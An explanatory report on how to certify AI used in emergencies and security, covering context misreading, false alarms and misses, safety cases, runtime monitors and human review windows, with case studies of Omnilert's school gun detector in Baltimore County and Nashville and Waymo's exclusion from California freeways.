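# How to certify that emergency-response and security AI reads its situation correctly before it acts

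## What it means to certify that a system reads its situation correctly

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in emergencies and security work, or prompt people to act. They flag guns on camera, screen emergency calls, drive through accident scenes, search collapsed buildings, and defend airspace and computer networks. Such a system can work exactly as designed and still do harm because it mistakes one kind of situation for another. Certifying it means deciding, before it goes into service, whether the evidence shows that it will recognise the situation it is in and detect situations its makers never planned for. That decision depends heavily on what staged tests can prove, whether a person has time to check the system's output, and how much real emergencies differ from the tests.

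In an invented example, a fire service flies a small drone with an ordinary camera and a thermal one through a burning apartment block. A model trained on labelled pictures marks every human figure as either a trapped person or a firefighter. When it marks a figure as a trapped person, the drone sends an alert and a two-person rescue crew sets off for that floor.

The drone's *operating context* is everything about its surroundings and task that determines which action is right: the smoke, the floor plan, who is in the building, where the crews are and what they need from the drone. Its *operational domain* is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer claims the drone is safe, such as residential buildings of up to ten floors in light or moderate smoke. (Car makers call this the operational design domain, and "operational domain model" is the term in safety guidance from the University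 of York.) A *context misreading* happens when the drone acts on a wrong account of the situation. For example, it might mark a resident in a reflective jacket as a firefighter, so no crew comes. A misreading also happens when the drone doesn't detect that it has left its domain, for example when it flies into a basement full of solvent drums and keeps marking figures as before.

### Four tasks

Reading a situation correctly takes four things. The drone must perceive what is there, such as a warm shape low against a wall. It must classify the situation, in this case as a resident who cannot get out. It must predict what will happen next, for instance that the corridor will be impassable in two minutes. And it must detect when it is in a situation it was not built for.

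The first three come from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. Her 1995 paper in the journal *Human Factors* defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of an environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their likely future state, as the engineers' association IEEE recounts in *Situational Awareness*. Endsley was describing human operators, and her definition fits machines least well at the second step, comprehension. An operator comprehends a scene in light of a goal, while an image classifier picks the closest label from a fixed list, which has two entries in the drone's case.

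The fourth task needs to be separate because of that fixed list. A large dog, a shop mannequin or a police officer will get one of the two labels, possibly with high confidence. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, from a British professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022), includes the objective that a system tolerate inputs inconsistent with its training data. It assigns this objective to the architecture around the learned component, rather than to the component itself. *Closing the gaps*, a report on automated driving (Burton and McDermid, 2023), gives a reason. Under what it calls ontological uncertainty, a system is unaware that its knowledge is incomplete, so the remedy has to come from outside it.

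### False alarms and misses

A *false alarm* is a report of a danger that is absent, as when the drone marks a kneeling firefighter as a trapped person. A *miss* is a failure to report a danger that is present, as with the resident in the reflective jacket. The operator can reduce either kind of error by changing the confidence score required for an alert, but without a better model or better sensors, fewer misses generally mean more false alarms. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off or how rare the real danger is, which affects how many alerts are false.

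Many software systems can tolerate false alarms and misses because someone can correct them later. A bank that blocks a genuine card payment apologises and releases the money. In the burning building, a false alarm sends two people up a dangerous staircase to a colleague who didn't need help, and away from the floor where somebody did. A miss leaves a resident in the smoke. The fire keeps growing while people work out which error has occurred, so they may have well under a minute to correct it.

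### Certificates, licences and safety cases

A fire chief who asks whether the drone has "approval" could mean several things, one of which is whether it has a *safety case*. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance, ASEMS, follows a defence standard in defining this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and must show that the system is safe for one stated use in one stated setting. An argument about apartment blocks therefore does not carry over to a chemical plant. The project that develops or buys the system produces the safety case, and a regulator or certification authority judges it if the system needs outside approval.

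*Certification* is a formal decision by a regulator, an independent assessor or, under some laws, the maker itself that a system meets stated requirements. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use the word more strictly. In their *Conformity assessment* (2020), only an independent third party certifies, and a maker who vouches for its own product issues a "declaration". The IEC's online dictionary, Electropedia, marks the term "self-certification" as deprecated in its entry *first-party attestation* because people confuse it with the work of certification bodies. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore check who signed it.

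A *licence* is legal permission from a public authority, usually with conditions. The front matter of *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that legally binding requirements are stated only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. A certificate alone does not have this force. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. For the drone, the manufacturer might write the safety case, a test house might certify the machine against a standard, and the aviation authority might license the fire service to fly it, and any one of them could refuse after the others had agreed.

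To stay valid, a certificate also needs repeated checks, which ISO/IEC call "surveillance", and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. Monthly retraining makes this system harder to maintain, because a drone flying in June uses a somewhat different model from the one the assessor tested in January.

### What counts as evidence

The most familiar evidence comes from scenario tests. A *scenario* is a described sequence of events and conditions: second floor, night, thick smoke on the stairs, one adult crouching, two firefighters walking past. Testers stage or simulate it and compare the drone's marks with the truth. How much a pass proves depends on *coverage*, the share of real-world situations that the tests represent, and rare events are hard to cover.

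Statistics from use avoid that problem because they count errors in real fires, but a new system has no such statistics. The manufacturer can borrow figures from an earlier model or another country, though under ASEMS a contractor who does so should demonstrate that the old data apply to the updated system. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, verification confirms that claims about results already obtained are truthful, while validation confirms only that claims about intended future use are plausible. A decision before deployment is mostly validation.

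An audit examines the developer's practices, including where the training pictures came from, who checked the labels, and what happens to error reports from crews. It can expose carelessness, but even a careful developer may ship a model that fails in a particular corridor.

The other two main sources of evidence are demonstrations that the system's safeguards work. One safeguard is human review. The other is a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that watches a system in use and restricts or stops it when its assumptions fail. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces the idea to the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a decision module switches control to a simple, verified fallback when the complex component nears the edge of its safe envelope. On the drone, the fallback would be a *minimum-risk action*, which is what a system does when it can no longer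 rely on its reading of the situation. The drone might back out along its entry route and notify the commander that it has stopped marking figures.

A monitor needs something it can measure, such as air temperature or smoke density. No simple instrument can determine whether a figure is a firefighter, which is the question the model was there to answer. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a measurement. *GURU* cites a 2019 finding that such uncertainty estimates degrade when the data shift away from the training set, which is when an independent check matters most. A second drone with the same software would not help much either. *GURU* also reports that in nuclear control systems the main concern about common-cause failures is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is diversity of design.

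### When human review can help

*Human review* is a check of a system's reading or proposed action by a person who has the power to stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of ambition for human review: taking over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, catching its errors, and, which is hardest, combining person and machine so that they outperform either alone. Overseers can fail at each level by overlooking wrong outputs, or by seeing them and not intervening effectively. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The paper also warns against oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

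Time is the easiest of these means to check on paper. The *review window* is the time between a system's alert and the last moment at which the resulting action can still be stopped. Review helps only if

**time to review + time to deliver the decision < review window**

Suppose a rescue crew takes 40 seconds from the alert to reach a stairwell where radios do not work. A reviewer at the command vehicle takes 25 seconds to study the thermal picture and decide, and an order takes 10 seconds to reach the crew, so a recall arrives after 35 seconds, with 5 seconds to spare. If two alerts for different crews arrive together, the reviewer starts on the second one after 25 seconds, and its recall arrives at 25 + 25 + 10 = 60 seconds, when that crew has been out of contact for 20 seconds. The review is then too late for the second crew, even though the reviewer, the radio and the written procedure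 are the same.

Nuclear regulators long ago addressed a similar problem, that of plant operators who must work valves by hand during a fire. The NRC compares the time available, from the cue to the harm, with the time needed to diagnose the problem and carry out the action. It calls an action *feasible* if a crew can do it in the available time, which one success in three attempts would show. An action is *reliable* if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. That requires spare time, because demonstrations leave out smoke, locked doors, stiff handwheels and frightened people. The NRC also wants demonstration crews chosen at random, not just from those most recently trained, and tools kept in their usual places. By this standard, the drone's 5 seconds seem to leave little margin. The NRC treats even "tens of minutes, at most" as a short time that calls for much more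 rigorous analysis, and accepts that its pass-or-fail criteria may not be usable in such conditions.

A median response time can also mislead, because half of all responses are slower. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* uses a median in its margin calculation. For AI in computer security, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes time-criticality one of five criteria for deciding where a system may run unsupervised, and reserves for people a last-resort authority to halt it. Unless people have rehearsed giving a stop order, nobody knows how long it will take to deliver.

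Even a long review window doesn't help catch misses. A reviewer who sees only alerts can catch a false alarm, but the system raises no alert for the resident in the reflective jacket, so the reviewer has nothing to check. The fire service could have someone watch the whole video feed, but that would mean far more work per reviewer. It could also hold every crew until a reviewer confirms the alert, which would stop crews leaving on alerts the reviewer rejects but make each person who really is trapped wait another 35 seconds.

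### Why learned components are hard to certify

Older certification assumes that engineers can write down correct behaviour in advance and then check that the system conforms. According to Burton and McDermid, analysts following ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, model the system, ask what happens if each component fails, and remove or contain the dangerous failures. But when the drone misreads the jacket, no component has failed. The assessor also has no rule to check the drone's reading against, because nobody knows how to write one that picks trapped people out of thermal pixels. That is why the manufacturer trained a model, using pictures in place of the missing specification.

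Burton and McDermid call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify the *semantic gap*. The fire service wanted the drone to find anyone who needed rescue, but the specification required it to distinguish trapped people from firefighters. If the drone labels a trapped firefighter "firefighter", it meets the specification but fails to identify someone who needs rescue. More testing against the same two labels would not reveal the fault.

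A newer vehicle standard, ISO 21448, addresses harm that occurs when no part has failed. Developers search for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that expose a system's limitations, and then argue that those still undiscovered are sufficiently unlikely. According to Burton and McDermid, some will inevitably remain in complex systems, and the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for how few are acceptable. Certifiers therefore have to set that criterion largely on their own.

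Views on how far this undermines existing practice differ partly in emphasis. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that established safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need supplementing, above all where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The York method of building the safety case on the operating context is part of this line of work. SCSC asks developers to define acceptably safe behaviour for the whole machine, which is easier than defining it for pixels, but concedes that its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice. The UK government booklet *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* attributes the difficulty to these systems' ability to respond to the unexpected, which is also the quality buyers want.

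Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, are more guarded. They find gaps that developers and assessors must close before autonomous AI reaches a level of integrity comparable to conventional safety-critical systems. They trace these gaps to uncertainty in the assurance arguments, and say only that a combination of extensions to current methods "may go some way" towards reducing them. If they are right, the drone's battery and its figure-marking model could have the same certificate but very different amounts of assurance behind it.

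## A school gun detector and the police response to a cancelled alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police drew their guns on a group of teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed and searched 16-year-old Taki Allen. A camera system had reported a gun in his hand, but he had been eating a bag of Doritos. School safety staff had looked at the picture and cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Unlike the reviewer in the invented drone example, who had only seconds, the Kenwood reviewers had plenty of time and reached the right answer, yet the armed response went ahead.

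### How the detector works

Gun Detect, a system from the Virginia company Omnilert, runs on cameras that a school already has. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, its software searches image frames for people and the objects around them. It then estimates how likely an object is to be a weapon. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, if the estimate reaches a set threshold, the image goes to Omnilert's monitoring staff, and if they pass it on, school security staff receive enlarged pictures, video and the alert's current status. School officials then decide whether to involve the police.

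Customers can change this arrangement. Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation* says the product always keeps a "human in the loop", but also offers to deliver alerts "verified or unverified" to a customer's security centre. Two schools with the same software may therefore have different amounts of checking between the camera and the police, and a certificate for the software alone would not cover that checking.

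Baltimore County's public school district adopted the system in 2023 and had it in all its schools by the following spring. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* explains that trained staff in its Department of School Safety review each alert immediately. The department notifies the police if they validate the alert, and nobody is supposed to do anything more if they cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

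### From the alert to the armed stop

According to the district's timeline, Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. Between 7:05 and 7:06, three people reviewed and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a police department official who works with schools. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

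Allen and three friends later sued, and their complaint puts the police there slightly earlier. They allege that six police cars had surrounded them by 7:21 (Focal News, *Lawsuit*, 2026). They also allege that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, and that officers forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them (Simpson, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, 2026). WMAR-2 News reports that body-camera footage shows officers handcuffing and searching Allen (*Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert that falsely identified*). The footage also shows several officers studying the alert picture and concluding that it looked more like a bag than a weapon.

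Accounts conflict on what Omnilert's reviewers decided before the district's staff saw the image. Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, told The Banner that the image closely resembled a gun being held, and that the monitoring team had "verified and forwarded" it for the district to assess. The students allege that the reviewers failed to notice a mistake. The district's timeline starts with its own staff and doesn't mention Omnilert's reviewers.

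Nobody disputes that the reviewers forwarded the image, but there is disagreement about what "verified" meant. It could mean that a person had confirmed a gun, or only that a person thought the object looked enough like one for somebody else to decide. Mitchell's wording fits the weaker meaning better. He also maintained that the object still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Allen, who also saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips. An administrator who thinks a person has confirmed a gun has good reason to call the police, but one who thinks the image still needs a decision has reason to wait for the safety department.

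### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Kenwood appears to pass the review-window test easily, because the review took at most two minutes and the first officer arrived 19 minutes after the alert.

But delivering the decision meant reaching everyone who had the alert. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the incident, found that 15 people had received it, five in the school system and ten in the police department, The Banner reports. Any of them could pick up a phone. A cancellation helps only if it overtakes the alert on every channel the alert used, so the test applies separately to each recipient:

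**time to review + time for this recipient to notice the cancellation < time until this recipient acts**

The principal acted 13 minutes after the alert. The review took two of those minutes, and the principal did not notice the cancellation during the other eleven.

The inspector general linked the missed cancellation to how the principal viewed the alert on a phone. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand could cause a user to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and speaking with police who had already cleared the grounds.

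Extra recipients add to this risk even if each one is fairly careful. As an invented example, suppose each of 12 recipients outside the review team has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation and then calling the police. If their lapses are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. With two recipients, it would be about 4%.

Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. He said the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents when the system flagged students playing with toy weapons, so his claim evidently depends on what counts as a false positive. Sending alerts only to the security team prevents them from reaching police the way the Kenwood alert did, and the inspector general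 recommended that Baltimore County review how many people get alerts.

A separate weakness on the police side was that the district loses control of the alert notifications once law enforcement is involved, according to the inspector general's findings in WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking* the bag for a gun. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the police department, but the students allege that the officers who responded had not seen the cancellation. By then the alert had also become a phone call about a suspicious person with a weapon, which has no status that somebody can look up, unlike an entry in Omnilert's system.

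Six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes using that interval. *Four Black teenagers deserved safety… They were met with guns* recommends that dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that they tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. Dispatch seems a sensible place for the check, because principals, safety managers and resource officers all go through it to request patrol cars. The check depends on the caller mentioning that the report came from a camera, and it would take some time in a real shooting.

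### What the inspector general found and what the students allege

The inspector general issued a report in November 2025. The students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials in Baltimore County Circuit Court on 17 November 2026, in a case called *Allen v. Omnilert*. No court has yet tested their allegations. The report and the complaint agree that staff cancelled the alert and the principal passed it on anyway, but they differ on how much the technology is to blame.

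The inspector general concluded that the software reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip or pocket, rather than simply mistaking a blue bag for a gun. The students' lawyers say it mistook a bag of chips for a firearm. They add that the alert reported a 90% probability of a gun (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). The two descriptions are compatible, but the inspector general's is more useful to a tester because it suggests that phones, wallets and water bottles held at the same angle could set off the same alert.

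The inspector general also found no racial bias in the system, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and does not consider a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects this finding. The inspector general's reasoning is not enough to support it, because a detector that ignores race can still make more errors for some groups, for instance if contrast between a hand and an object affects its score. Checking for this would require comparing false alarm rates across groups. Davis also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, a decision the software did not make.

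The sharpest difference is over accuracy. The students allege, citing the inspector general, that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false positives. Matthews points out that the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years required notifying the police. Some of the others involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The students' figure counts a realistic toy pistol as a false positive if staff deal with it by phoning a parent, although most schools would probably want to know about it. "99% false" therefore overstates the finding, but at least 99 in 100 alerts from this system were no reason to send armed officers.

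The two accounts come closest on training. District officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. The students allege that officials failed to adopt adequate procedures for false alerts. They want damages and an order barring the county from using Gun Detect or anything comparable until it has trained its staff and has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. The district says it retrained all administrators in November 2025 and is adopting the inspector general's recommendations.

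### Why most gun alerts are false

Real guns are so rare in schools that even a good detector will produce mostly false alerts. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's system (the district says "over 7,000"). To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that each camera produces one false alarm per 1,000 days and that a real gun appears somewhere in the network's view once every two years. The network would then produce 9.5 false alarms a day, or about 6,900 for each real gun.

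If a reviewer stops 95% of the false alarms, about 350 still get through in the two years, roughly one every two days. Even if the detector and the reviewer never miss a real gun, an alert that reaches the school has about a 0.3% chance of being real. With 7,000 cameras, there would be about 5,100 false alarms before review and 260 after it, which changes little.

For half of the forwarded alerts to be real, the reviewer could forward only one false alarm in two years. With the same reviewer, each camera would have to average about 950 years between false alarms. No school district could confirm such a rate in a trial before buying, because even 1,000 cameras watched for a year would be expected to produce only about one false alarm.

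A second reviewer at the school who also stops 95% would reduce the 350 to about 17, but only if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, and pictures that fool one person tend to fool another. The Kenwood case is somewhat encouraging, because the district's reviewers rejected an image within two minutes after the vendor's reviewers had forwarded it.

The county's real figures are probably worse than the invented ones. Citing the inspector general's findings, Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, which is close to the invented reviewer's rate. But The Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 over two years, and these were the 4% left after filtering, the software flagged at least 50,000 objects, or about 68 a day. That is one for every 140 camera-days, about seven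 times the invented rate. The estimate is rough because the number of cameras grew and some of the flagged objects were replicas.

These numbers also make the alleged 90% probability doubtful. Fewer than 1% of all forwarded alerts needed the police, so if nine in ten alerts with that score really showed a gun, such scores would have to be very rare. The score probably reflects how closely an image resembles the gun pictures used in training, without accounting for how rarely anyone carries a gun past a school camera. Someone who reads "90%" on a phone can't easily know this, and automation bias makes the misunderstanding more dangerous.

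### The gun that the cameras missed in Nashville

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, Omnilert's Gun Detect system missed a real gun. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The system was running at the school but issued no alert before the shooting began, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*. Omnilert has said that the gunman was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading.

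On 1 May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student who survived the attack, sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. His lawyers allege that Omnilert knew or should have known of "significant operational limitations" that could cause missed detections in an emergency (*School shooting survivor sues AI gun detection firm failed to spot weapon*). They also allege that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

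The farther a gun is from the camera, the fewer pixels it spans. An ordinary camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip 10 metres wide at a distance of 5 metres. That gives 192 pixels per metre, so a 20-centimetre handgun spans about 38 pixels. At 20 metres the same gun spans about 10 pixels, and at 40 metres about 5. A hand around the grip hides part of the gun, and a gun inside a waistband or backpack is not visible at any distance.

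An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. The share of real guns that a system catches in time is the share that come into clear view of a camera, close enough and early enough, multiplied by the share of those that the software recognises. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of guns held openly within 10 metres of a camera, but only 30% of the guns brought into a school ever appear that way before a shot is fired. The system then catches 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%, of them in time. Both figures would be accurate, but a vendor would presumably advertise the 95%.

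If Omnilert's explanation is right, the Nashville gun was outside the system's operational domain, and the school needed to know beforehand which corridors and entrances that domain covered. A useful acceptance test would be to carry a replica gun along each likely route at different times of day, and mark on a map of the building where the system raises an alert and where it doesn't.

Human review could not have helped in Nashville, because there was no alert to review. Lowering the alert threshold might detect more distant or half-hidden guns, but it would also flag more phones and snack bags, the kind of false alarm that brought the police to Kenwood. Better camera coverage would detect more guns without changing the threshold, but each added camera would be another source of false alarms.

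### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025 a weapons detection system at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the school went into a "Code Red" lockdown. The OECD entry *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* describes the lockdown as automatic and reports no physical injuries. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence on whether a person looked at the image before the lockdown.

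If the lockdown really was automatic, a reviewer had no time to prevent it and could only shorten it. Some schools might accept that, because a few minutes behind locked doors frighten children but put them in much less danger than officers arriving with guns drawn, and in a real attack the early start could save lives. An assessor would therefore have to judge separately whether the system should lock doors before a person reviews the alert and whether it should call the police before then. Omnilert's announcement of the Baltimore County contract lists both actions, along with sending alerts, as automated responses that its product can start.

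Baltimore County had another reported false gun alert soon after Kenwood. According to *Incident 1250*, the AI Incident Database's entry on the Kenwood case, the alert came from Omnilert's system at Parkville High School in November 2025 and led staff to relocate students.

### Outside checks on gun detectors

Two federal mechanisms provide some outside scrutiny of such products, but neither is a licence to sell them or resembles the EU's certification requirements for high-risk AI.

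One is the SAFETY Act (Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act) of 2002, which lets companies apply to the US Department of Homeland Security for legal protection for anti-terrorism products. If the department grants a "designation", the seller's liability for claims arising from an act of terrorism is capped at an amount of insurance that the department sets. The department considers evidence that the product works, whether it is ready for use, how large the seller's liability could be, and whether the seller would withhold the product without protection. For a higher level, called "certification", the department also reviews whether the product will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use.

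The review addresses performance, but its purpose is to encourage companies to sell useful products that lawsuits might otherwise keep off the market. A school that sees the designation on a brochure learns that the department found the evidence good enough for that purpose, but not how many false alarms to expect from its own cameras or whether a cancellation will reach its principal. The protection applies only to events that the Secretary of Homeland Security determines to be acts of terrorism, so it would not cover a case like Kenwood.

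The other mechanism is advertising law. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company whose walk-through scanners use AI to pick out weapons at entrances. The FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. It cited a school where a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. The settlement required Evolv to stop making unsupported claims about its products' performance and to let certain school customers cancel their contracts.

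The Evolv case shows that a regulator can hold a security company to its accuracy claims, which gives other vendors a reason to measure accuracy before they advertise it. But the case came after schools had bought and relied on the scanners. The FTC also looks at what a company promised, so a vendor that makes few claims faces little risk of FTC action, even if its product performs badly.

The students' complaint quotes marketing in which Omnilert offers "reliable 24x7 monitoring" and says its system can tell guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's reporting. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable*, that these accuracy claims do not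 seem to hold up in real use. She said that to win against Omnilert, the students' lawyers will have to prove a direct link between its product and the harm, but that later mistakes by school officials and police do not necessarily cancel out the company's own negligence. A ruling that agreed with her on negligence would give vendors a financial reason to care about what happens to an alert after they send it.

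An independent trial could settle much of the factual argument. Testers with no stake in the sale would show the system real or replica guns and ordinary objects held like guns, at stated distances and in stated lighting. The inspector general's figures are the closest thing to an outside measurement in the Kenwood case, but they come from daily use and count only the alerts the system raised, so they don't measure how many guns it missed. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that districts test whether a system works as advertised before they buy it.

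### The defence that people make the decision

Omnilert and the district both defended the system by saying that its purpose is to send doubtful cases to people. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, told WMAR-2 News that the program had worked as intended, because its job is to flag possible threats for people to check. On this view, the system is working normally when it raises a false alarm that a reviewer catches.

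The record supports part of this. Omnilert's staff removed 96% of what the software flagged, and at Kenwood the district's reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes. A detector that had to be certain before alerting anyone would miss more guns, so it is reasonable to let people sort out the doubtful images.

The defence is weaker on what happened next, because the system sent the doubtful case to trained reviewers and, at the same time, to a dozen or so other people who had no role in the decision but could act on it. The principal was a human in the loop in the sense that she looked at the image and made a judgement, and that judgement brought the police. The defence also doesn't apply to Nashville, where the system sent no alert.

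A test of a product that relies on people has to include those people. Baltimore County could have run one cheaply before the system went live by sending a false alert on an ordinary evening, cancelling it after two minutes, and seeing whether any of the recipients still called the police. One drill would show at most that the procedure is feasible in the NRC's sense, not that it is reliable. To show reliability, the district would have to repeat the drill at different schools without warning the principals, but tell the dispatchers beforehand so that they don't send a patrol car. The district now plans to include reminders about Omnilert alerts in its annual scenario-based safety training.

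## Driverless cars at road closures and emergency scenes

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into lanes that construction crews had closed, and one had tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. A driverless car usually acts on its reading of the road within seconds, before anybody can check it, whereas the mistaken alert at Kenwood High School passed through several people before any officer drew a gun.

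### Why these scenes are hard to read

Painted lines, signs and traffic lights are fixed, so a driverless car can carry a map of them and compare it with what its sensors detect. A road crew or a police officer can override them in minutes. Cones close a lane that its markings still show as open, flares direct traffic around a wreck, and an officer waves cars through a red light. Whoever arrives first sets up the scene with whatever equipment they have in their vehicle, so the layout differs each time.

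Even a tidy row of cones is ambiguous to software. The Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the US federal standard for signs and markings, lets crews space cones along a closed lane up to two feet apart for every mile per hour of the speed limit. At 65 miles per hour that is 130 feet (40 metres), enough for a car to change lanes between cones without touching one. Software that handles cones only as objects to avoid will treat the closed lane as free space.

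Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the "traffic break", in which one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass, often to let crews clear debris or a crash further on. There are no cones or signs. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before moving to California, but guessed what the officer wanted, slowed down and stayed behind. A system that registers only a slow vehicle changing lanes has no basis for staying behind, because the normal response to a slow vehicle is to go round it.

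A driverless car must also remember an officer's hand signals when its view of the officer is blocked, as a human driver would. Waymo recalled its cars in November after one of them followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)). Hogan raises other difficult cases, such as a person who waves cars through a red light but is not a police officer, or a police detour onto a freeway that the car is not allowed to use because it is outside the car's operational domain.

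### The order of 11 November

Two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area prompted the order, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

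The DMV concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were at work. It said the Highway 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions (ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)).

The order bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing driverless cars on California freeways, but it does not withdraw Waymo's permit, and service on city streets continues. In effect, the DMV removed freeways from the operational domain it accepts. To return to them, Waymo must provide sufficient evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The DMV has given no timeline, and the condition as reported specifies no test or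 error rate.

Waymo restricted its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin at the same time, although the order did not cover those cities. It still tests on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

### The June fix and the incidents after it

Waymo had to explain its earlier corrective actions to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the agency, covers 3,871 cars and lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. One passenger posted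 that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops" (Barmann, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026).

Waymo gave two causes. In some cases the software failed to recognise the construction zone. In others it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, so it may have treated a closed lane as safer. Better cone detection would help only with the first problem.

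The June update addressed both. It improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in such zones. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. Bay Area freeway service was due to resume around the start of August.

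The new recall documents, which Rivers summarises, list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. So the cars could still misread a closure after the June update. Waymo told the public only that a car may enter and continue in a closed lane in "unusual circumstances". ISO 21448 calls such circumstances triggering conditions. Waymo found one set in April, another in May and apparently a third in the autumn, each time on public roads.

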